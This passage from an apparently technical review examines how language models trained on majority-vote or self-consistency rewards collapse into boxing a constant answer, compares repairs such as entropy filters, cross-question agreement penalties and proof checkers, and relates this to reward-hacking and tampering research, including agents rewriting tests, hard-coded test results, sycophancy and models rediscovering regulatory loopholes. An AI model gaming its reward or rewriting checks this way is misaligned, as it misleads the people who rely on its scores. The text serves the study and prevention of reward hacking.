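A constant answer can also score well before every rollout gives it, because the probabilities come from the policy being trained. If the policy has learned to box 0 regardless of the preceding reasoning, 0 is its most likely answer at every step, even just after it has derived 142, and the formula scores this as consistent reasoning. Taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model would work better, since that copy would probably assign 142 the highest probability at that point. This would help only if some rollout had boxed 142, making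 it a candidate.

CoVo adds a curiosity bonus for text to which the model assigns lower probability, to encourage exploration. Under the published formula, random words before a boxed 0 would get a larger bonus than a normal solution. Training on the bonus alone lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's GPQA score from 30.8% to 19.6%.

The accuracy results don't establish whether CoVo resists a collapse. On MATH-500, CoVo beat majority voting by only two questions out of 500 with the 3B Qwen model and by one with a 7B model, and the voting runs also finished with good scores. However, the paper's curves show that CoVo's rewards stayed accurate more reliably than majority voting's.

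### Dropping questions with too much or too little agreement

EMPO's entropy filter, which Zhang and colleagues added specifically to reduce reward hacking, has a lower and an upper threshold.

When all eight sampled answers are a boxed zero, their entropy is 0, so the filter drops the question. The constant answer then earns no reward instead of the top reward. But under GRPO, a unanimous group already has advantages of 0, so dropping the question changes nothing.

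The filter does more for groups that are almost unanimous. A group of seven 0s and one 12 has an entropy of 0.38. A lower threshold of 0.5, for example, would drop this group, so the single correct rollout would not receive an advantage of −2.65. The upper threshold also helps by removing the scattered groups in which a stray constant could win with very few votes.

Between the entropy thresholds, the filter can't distinguish a correct majority from an incorrect one. Five 0s and three other answers, all different, have an entropy of 1.07, the same as five 12s and three other answers, all different. EMPO reinforces the leading answer in both cases. The constant answer can therefore become more common on questions with moderate agreement until their entropy falls below the lower threshold. After that, training neither rewards nor corrects it on those questions. EMPO also has no KL penalty to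 pull the model back towards its original behaviour.

EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%. This large gain reflects the method as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

Filters on the questions have a similar limit. In *KnowRL* (2025), a model writes its own tasks and earns a reward for judging consistently whether it can do them. The method filters out tasks that make agreement easy, since the model could otherwise raise its agreement by choosing them. But a model that gives the same verdict on every task would still agree with itself, however hard and varied the filters require the tasks to be.

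### Subtracting agreement between different questions

Economists found a more direct answer to the problem of people who all give the same report. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, compare people's reports across several tasks. Their method pays two people for agreeing on the same task and charges them for agreeing on different ones. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the approach beyond two possible answers. In the simplest case, the expected score is

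score = P(match on the same question) − P(match on different questions).

Honest answers should agree because of the question. If two people agree just as often when answering different questions, we can't learn anything about either question from their agreement.

| What the model boxes | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
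| Its honest answer, sometimes wrong | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| The correct answer every time | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The first number in the question | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

This is the first repair in this section that removes the constant answer's reward without using ground truth. As a training reward, it could use the answers that the parser has already extracted. Each rollout would earn the share of other rollouts for its question that give the same answer, minus the share of rollouts for other questions that give that answer.

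The subtraction should also stop the habit from growing. Suppose a model boxes 0 in 20% of its rollouts for every question, which cuts the leading ordinary answer's share on a hard question from 12.5% to 10%. Without the subtraction, 0 wins the vote. With it, 0 scores 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, while the ordinary answer scores 0.10 − 0.016, or about 0.08, if it makes up 1.6% of the boxed answers on other questions. The ordinary answer wins however common the habit is, as long as the habit is equally common on every question and the ordinary answer is more frequent on its own question than on others.

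It could even reverse a collapse. Suppose one of 32 rollouts for a question returns to 12, and all the other boxed answers in the batch are 0. The 12 gets a reward of 0 because no other answer matches it. Each of the question's 31 zeros gets 30/31 − 1, or −0.03. Training would therefore encourage the 12, whereas an ordinary vote would strongly discourage it. These calculations cover simple cases. In a real run, rewards would be noisier and the model's habits would vary between questions.

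One drawback is a bias against correct answers that are common. If 10% of all boxes correctly contain 1, each correct 1 loses 0.10 from its score, while a correct 142 loses almost nothing. This matters more for multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible answers.

The last row of the table is the bigger problem. A model that always boxes the first number in the question gives the same answer every time it sees that question and rarely gives the same answer to different questions, so it scores as well as a model that is always right. The subtraction requires answers to depend on the question, but not to be correct. There is no documented case of a model learning this rule in voting-based training, but it is almost as simple as boxing 0. Rewording the questions would catch it only when the rewording changes which number comes first.

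Using different models could help, since they are less likely to have picked up the same habit in training. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses several different language models to judge a generator's answers and scores each judge on the statistical relationship between its reports and the others'. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0, because its reports carry no information about the other judges' reports. The method doesn't update any weights, so it doesn't test what would happen over thousands of training steps. Judges that share a superficial preference, such as one for longer answers, could still agree for the wrong reason.

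### Cheap signals and spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this weakness when the graders are people, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Someone grading an essay can read it carefully or look at something easy, such as its length. If every grader uses length, the grades agree and still vary between essays, without anyone having to read them. The first number in a mathematics question is the same kind of signal for a model.

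Their alternative is to check some reports against a trusted evaluation and pay a flat amount for the rest. They show that adding peer prediction to the spot checks can require more checking than spot checks alone, because paying for agreement gives people a reason to coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to get.

Suppose a share c of a model's training questions have known answers, and the model can't tell which ones. When it tries to solve the problems, it is right half of the time and matches the majority 60% of the time. When it always boxes 0, it matches the majority every time but is right on 1% of the questions with known answers.

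| Reward on the unlabelled questions | Average when it tries to solve them | Average when it boxes 0 | Labelled share needed for solving to pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.6(1 − c) + 0.5c | (1 − c) + 0.01c | About 45% |
| The same amount for every answer | (1 − c)k + 0.5c | (1 − c)k + 0.01c | Anything above 0 |

Here k is the flat reward. When votes decide the reward on unlabelled questions, a few known answers aren't enough to make honest work a better policy than the constant answer. A developer could reduce the share of labelled questions needed by giving them more weight. Training would also depend on more than these averages, because GRPO compares rollouts only within a question.

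Unlike a person, who can still give useful grades for a flat payment if they expect to be checked, a model learns nothing from a flat reward. The second row therefore amounts to training on the labelled questions alone. That works with enough questions, but a model can memorise a very small set, as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct apparently did with eight. Using the labels only to decide when to stop training requires fewer of them but doesn't change the reward.

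### Rewards from outside the model

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without knowing it in advance. It can run the model's code against tests, and a function that returns 0 for every input will fail any test with a different expected output. But if the model writes the tests from its own solutions, the reward again measures whether the model agrees with itself.

In mathematics, Chen and colleagues' JURY-RL method combines a vote with a proof checker. The vote selects one candidate answer, and the rollouts that gave it receive a reward only if the checker can verify the answer in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A model that always answers 0 can win every vote, but it receives no reward from this check on a question whose answer is 12. Checking only the winning answer also takes much less computation than checking all the rollouts.

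The difficulty then lies in translating the question into a formal statement, because Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement but not that the statement means the same as the original question. Some correct answers will also go unproved, so the method needs another reward for when no proof is found. In those cases, JURY-RL drops the majority answer and spreads a reward over the remaining answers, which avoids reinforcing an unverified constant answer.

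Other problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a way to make 24 from four given numbers can take many attempts, but checking a proposed expression takes only a little arithmetic. He and colleagues explored self-verification on such problems and reported early evidence that it may avoid the limits they found with votes and confidence. However, a model that checks its own work might learn to accept a boxed 0, which a program that evaluates the expression would reject.

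Many questions have no such check. To check an answer to the sucrose problem, the program would need a formula for the mole fraction and the right values to put into it, which is nearly an answer key. Checking an answer to an open scientific question might require an experiment.

The repairs also differ in cost:

| Repair | Average reward when every box holds 0 | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Co-rewarding, reworded questions | 1 | A larger model to rewrite the questions, and a second set of rollouts |
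| Co-rewarding, slow teacher | 1 once the teacher also boxes 0 | A second set of rollouts from the teacher |
| RESTRAIN | 1 | One round of sampling from the untrained model |
| CoVo | 1, plus the curiosity bonus | A probability for every candidate answer at every step |
| EMPO's filter | None, because it drops the question | Almost none |
| Subtracting agreement across questions | 0 | Almost none |
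| Known answers to some questions | Close to 0 on those questions | Expert labels |
| Proof checker | 0 unless the checker verifies 0 as the answer | Formal translation and a search for proofs |

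## How these exploits fit the research on reward hacking

Researchers had described most parts of these collapses years before anyone trained a language model on its own votes. Their definitions are precise enough to test on a model that always gives the same answer, but they allow two interpretations of what kind of failure this is.

### From a cleaning robot to a vote

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking among five practical research problems. In its example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could close its eyes instead of cleaning.

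"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six sources of reward hacking, and feedback loops are the most similar to voting. In its example, an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them even more popular, so a brief burst of clicks can make an ad permanently dominant. After that, clicks are a poor measure of which ads are useful. A majority vote creates the same loop because training reinforces the leading answer, which then gets more votes in the next round.

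As one remedy, they suggest training the reward function in advance, out of the agent's reach, and then keeping it fixed, though they note that it can then no longer learn. Shafayat and colleagues' stored votes follow the same design and have the same drawback.

The definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020). One of its everyday examples is a student who copies another student's homework to get a good mark. Copying normally earns a good mark only if the other student was right. Rewarding answers by vote is like marking homework by comparing the students' answers with each other, so a whole class that copied the same wrong answer would get full marks.

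### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. Amodei and colleagues count it among their six sources and treat feedback loops as a special case, in which the measure reinforces itself. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms behind the law, and a majority vote shows at least three of them:

| Kind | How the measure fails | In a majority vote |
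|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky ones | A few rollouts happen to agree on a wrong answer |
| Extremal | A relation that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones | 28 votes out of 32 can be good evidence before training, but 32 out of 32 for a constant 0 is no evidence after it |
| Causal | Raising the measure doesn't raise what it measured | Knowing the answer makes rollouts agree, but making them agree doesn't teach them the answer |
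| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | No clear case, since the collapsed models show no separate aim |

Using more rollouts per question reduces the regressional error but not the extremal and causal errors, which cause most of the damage in a collapse.

### Two policies in opposite order

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward. Let J be a policy's expected reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

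J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. If it earns reward only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning two rooms is better. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen.

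Suppose one policy is right in 60% of its rollouts on every question, and its wrong answers vary. Another policy always boxes 0, which is the correct answer to 1% of the questions.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|
| Often right, but disagrees with itself | 0.60 | About 0.60 |
| Always boxes 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

Accuracy ranks the first policy higher and the vote ranks the second higher, so agreement is a hackable proxy for accuracy.

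The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, not that training would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict test because nobody can reliably predict which policy reinforcement learning will reach. They also describe a typical course of training, in which the true and proxy rewards rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO followed this pattern.

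The main theorem in the same work doesn't carry over to votes so easily. Under the theorem, if every possible policy is allowed, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies the same way or one of them rates every policy equally. The proof requires a policy's expected reward to be linear in how often it takes each action, and a reward for agreement isn't. For example, a policy that always boxes 12 averages 1, and so does one that always boxes 0. A third policy that flips a coin for each rollout to choose between 12 and 0 would also average 1 under a linear reward. Under a vote with eight rollouts, it averages about 0.64 because the boxed answers disagree.

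Stored votes make the reward linear again because each answer has a fixed value. The theorem therefore applies, and it counts stored votes as hackable if they contain errors. Suppose 60% of the stored labels are right. A policy that reproduces every label has a reward of 1 and an accuracy of 60%, while a policy that is always right has a reward of 0.60 and an accuracy of 100%. For a model that started at 45% accuracy, reproducing the labels would be a clear improvement, but the strict definition puts this in the same category as boxing 0 for every problem.

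*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that separates them. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy:

J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_base).

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this inequality and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' test. The stored labels pass because 0.60 is more than 0.45, while the constant answer fails because 0.01 is less. When votes are taken again at every step, the result depends on which of the highest-reward policies training finds, since a policy that is always right also earns the maximum reward.

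### Gaming the rule or moving the target

When the reward comes from a vote over the policy's own answers, the policy also supplies the target, so always giving the same answer could count as gaming a fixed rule or as tampering with the reward itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process and excludes gaming from it.

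In their test for tampering with a reward function, the user assumes certain conditions under which the implemented reward will come to match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making some of those conditions fail. In their example, an agent in a small grid world should collect diamonds, but its reward function starts out favouring rocks. The user will correct this if the agent passes by. The agent can prevent the correction by avoiding the user, or it can step on a tile that changes what earns reward.

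The case for classifying the constant answer as gaming rather than tampering is that the reward process keeps working. The vote-counting program doesn't change during the collapse. Each rollout writes an answer in the box, as the prompt asks, and the program counts it correctly. The developers also meant the policy's answers to set the target, so influencing the target can't be inappropriate in itself. If it were, a model that improved its votes by getting better at mathematics would be tampering too.

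The exploit can be classed as tampering if we write the reward as R(answer; θ), where θ is the target answer. The comparison between the two is fixed, but the policy can change θ, just as the agent can change the tile in the grid world. Developers intend θ to be the true answer and rely on the vote to approximate it, which works only while the rollouts attempt the question and make different mistakes. A policy that boxes 0 for every question violates that condition and sets θ to 0, which every rollout can match. This closely fits Everitt and colleagues' test. It also resembles what they call feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the data that shape its reward function.

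Both arguments are sound, and the difference between them is what counts as part of the reward function. The policy is gaming the reward function if that function includes the vote, but tampering with θ if it includes only the comparison with θ. Everitt and colleagues accept that their definition depends on such choices. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise".

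Whether this counts as tampering also depends on whether the agent is a single rollout or the policy. One rollout among 32 can rarely change the target, and a developer could remove that influence by excluding each rollout's own vote from its target. A policy that always gives the same answer would still earn a reward of 1, because the other 31 votes come from the same policy. So "tampering" describes what the policy does over many updates better than it describes what a single response does.

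"Specification gaming" is the safer name because Krakovna and colleagues' definition applies wherever the boundary lies. But treating the collapse as tampering is more useful for choosing a repair. One solution Everitt and colleagues propose is to use the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had acted instead of the agent. Stored votes do roughly this, with the untrained model as the safe policy. The slow teacher in *Co-rewarding* doesn't, because it follows the policy in training. Everitt and colleagues also point out that preventing tampering doesn't supply a good reward function. Stored votes, for example, can still reward wrong answers.

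### Beside a rewritten test

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort exploits into four levels by what they attack:

- Feature level: surface traits that go with high scores, such as length, flattery or formatting
- Representation level: shortcuts in the reasoning that a grader of final answers can't detect
- Evaluator level: the weaknesses of a particular judge or reward model
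- Environment level: the tests, tools and logs through which people check the work

A boxed 0 looks like a feature-level exploit, and the survey lists formatting exploits at that level. But the survey's explanation for that level doesn't fit it well. Long or flattering answers score well because a reward model has learned that human raters tended to like them, and no one has shown a preference for zeros.

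These exploits better match co-adaptation, the survey's term for a policy and its evaluator changing together and developing shared blind spots. This takes repeated rounds of retraining when the evaluator is a trained judge, but a vote is computed from the policy's own answers, so it changes with every policy update.

According to the survey, the levels escalate as models become more capable, and hacking in large models rarely looks like a total collapse at the task. The constant answer fits neither pattern, because it takes almost no capability and can reduce accuracy on boxed answers to nearly zero.

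At the environment level, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that has to make software pass its tests and instead attacks the grader by rewriting the tests so that they always succeed. Restoring the original test file would show that the software fails, and locking the file beforehand would have prevented the exploit. Neither measure would work for a consensus vote. A recount would give the same result because the grader worked as written, and the developer can't lock the answer boxes because the model has to write in them.

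### Does an exploit need a plan?

In at least one experiment, a model received explicit instructions to prefer consistency to accuracy. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) raised a model's reward by changing its system prompt but not its weights. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered questions, and a more advanced model read the answers and rewards, then proposed a better prompt.

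The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For half of them, the input included a made-up earlier conversation in which the assistant had already given a wrong answer. The model received a reward for repeating that wrong answer on those questions and for answering correctly on the rest.

The best prompt for this task describes the model as an answering engine for a reward that "prioritizes consistency over accuracy". It tells the model to look for an earlier answer and repeat its letter, even if the letter is wrong and the user asks for a fresh look. If there is no earlier answer, the prompt tells the model to solve the problem correctly.

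With this prompt, the model's proxy reward was 0.86 and its true reward was 0.40. Half of the questions had a planted answer, and the model repeated it on 94% of them. Those answers contribute about 0.47 to the proxy reward. The remaining 0.39 comes from the other half of the questions, which implies an accuracy of about 78% on them. Nearly all of the true reward also comes from that half, so the model could still answer questions correctly when no answer was planted.

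The result is less like majority voting than its wording suggests, because "consistency" here means repeating one planted answer, not agreement among fresh samples. Biddulph and Carroll had also told the second model to look for ways to exploit the reward, because the models they tried seemed reluctant to suggest any. They had therefore partly asked for the plan in the prompt.

The same work includes models trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. When these models exploited the reward often, the exploit appeared less consistently in their written reasoning than in the optimised prompts. Changing a model's weights can therefore produce the exploit without a written description of it.

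Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, give further evidence that models can find exploits without being asked to. They took 32 sets of real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a model to get the best outcome under the old rules, without mentioning loopholes in its instructions. Whenever the model found one, the next prompt included a new rule closing it. During training, the model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. A version that saw the same kind of growing list of rules but never updated its weights found 43%, so the list doesn't explain the whole result.

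The experiment shows that a reward and enough updates can lead a model to an exploit without any instruction to find one. It can't show that the models had no plan, because they wrote out strategies in plain language. None of the formal definitions requires intent, since they compare only the rewards that policies earn.

The collapsed models fit this picture, since their printed responses state no plan to match the other rollouts. One response consists of a few stray words and a boxed 1, and another is sound arithmetic up to the final line. The training updates alone can explain both. A monitor that looks for a stated intention to cheat would miss the second response, but one that compares the working with the boxed answer would catch it.

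Biddulph and Carroll suggest using prompt optimisation to find flaws in a reward before training on it. With a majority-vote reward, the second model might well propose "always answer 0", and a developer would learn of the problem for much less than a training run costs. This is a prediction, since their experiments didn't include such a reward.

### Consistency training outside mathematics

Voting is one form of consistency training, which means any procedure that makes a model agree with itself across samples, across wordings of a prompt or in its internal activations. Most of these methods need no labels, so developers can use them on subjects that have no answer key.

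Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models with deliberately planted faults. They first fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four:

- Reward hacking, such as hard-coding the expected results of software tests
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model harmful more widely
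- Spurious correlation, such as predicting a restaurant's rating from the mention of its ambiance
- Sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6)

They then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. The last two columns of the table show the results for two of the methods. Bias-augmented training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue, and activation training teaches it to keep its internal activations the same in both cases.

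| Planted fault | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Activation training, mean change in points | Bias-augmented training, mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training reduces reward hacking here, even though a consensus reward can cause it. Africa and Mani explain this by proposing that consistency weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. The reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, while the sycophantic ones followed a fixed template of praise and agreement. When two models of different sizes produced training labels for the same prompts, the labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. On this account, consistency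 training should strengthen the habit of always giving the same answer, because no behaviour is more coherent.

In a control experiment, Africa and Mani fine-tuned each model on a single answer it had written to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking still decreased in 70% of runs, so much of the benefit seems to come from training models on their own ordinary text. Sycophancy hardly changed in the control (−0.7 points), but it rose by 4.2 points when models were trained on the answers they were most confident in. The increase in sycophancy therefore seems more closely tied to consistency than the decrease in reward hacking does.

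None of the seven methods recomputes a majority vote during reinforcement learning, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often voting would have the same effect. The faults were also artificial, and self-training is likely to reinforce sycophancy in a model that starts out sycophantic. In Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but barely changed in the versions already trained on human feedback. Training for consistency after that stage may do much less harm.

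### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency much more than they do. Ordinary training scores one response at a time, so it misses some faults. For example, a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until someone asks the same question while stating the opposite opinion and gets the opposite answer. They therefore propose scoring related responses together, with a function φ that is 0 when the responses are consistent and −1 when they aren't.

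This is less opposed to Africa and Mani's findings than the two titles suggest. Pres and colleagues cite those findings, and they accept that a model could satisfy φ with useless answers, such as ones too cautious to contradict each other. They therefore want to combine φ with an ordinary objective L that scores single responses:

maximise L + λ × (average φ).

This excludes a constant answer only if the weight λ is small enough. Suppose L is accuracy on questions with known answers. An honest model is right 60% of the time and contradicts itself on 30% of related pairs, so it scores 0.6 − 0.3λ. A model that always boxes 0 never contradicts itself and is right 1% of the time, so it scores 0.01. The honest model scores higher as long as λ is below about 2.

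Pres and colleagues also allow L to be a penalty for moving away from a reference model. That is a much weaker safeguard, since the small KL penalties in the documented runs didn't prevent a collapse.

One advantage of the proposal over a plain vote is that φ can require answers to differ. For example, a model gets −1 if it calls two contradictory statements true. Similarly, a developer could ask how many edges a cube has, then ask for one more than that number, and require the second answer to be larger by 1. A model that boxed 0 both times would fail, but one that boxed 0 and then 1 would pass, as would one that boxed the correct answers, 12 and 13.
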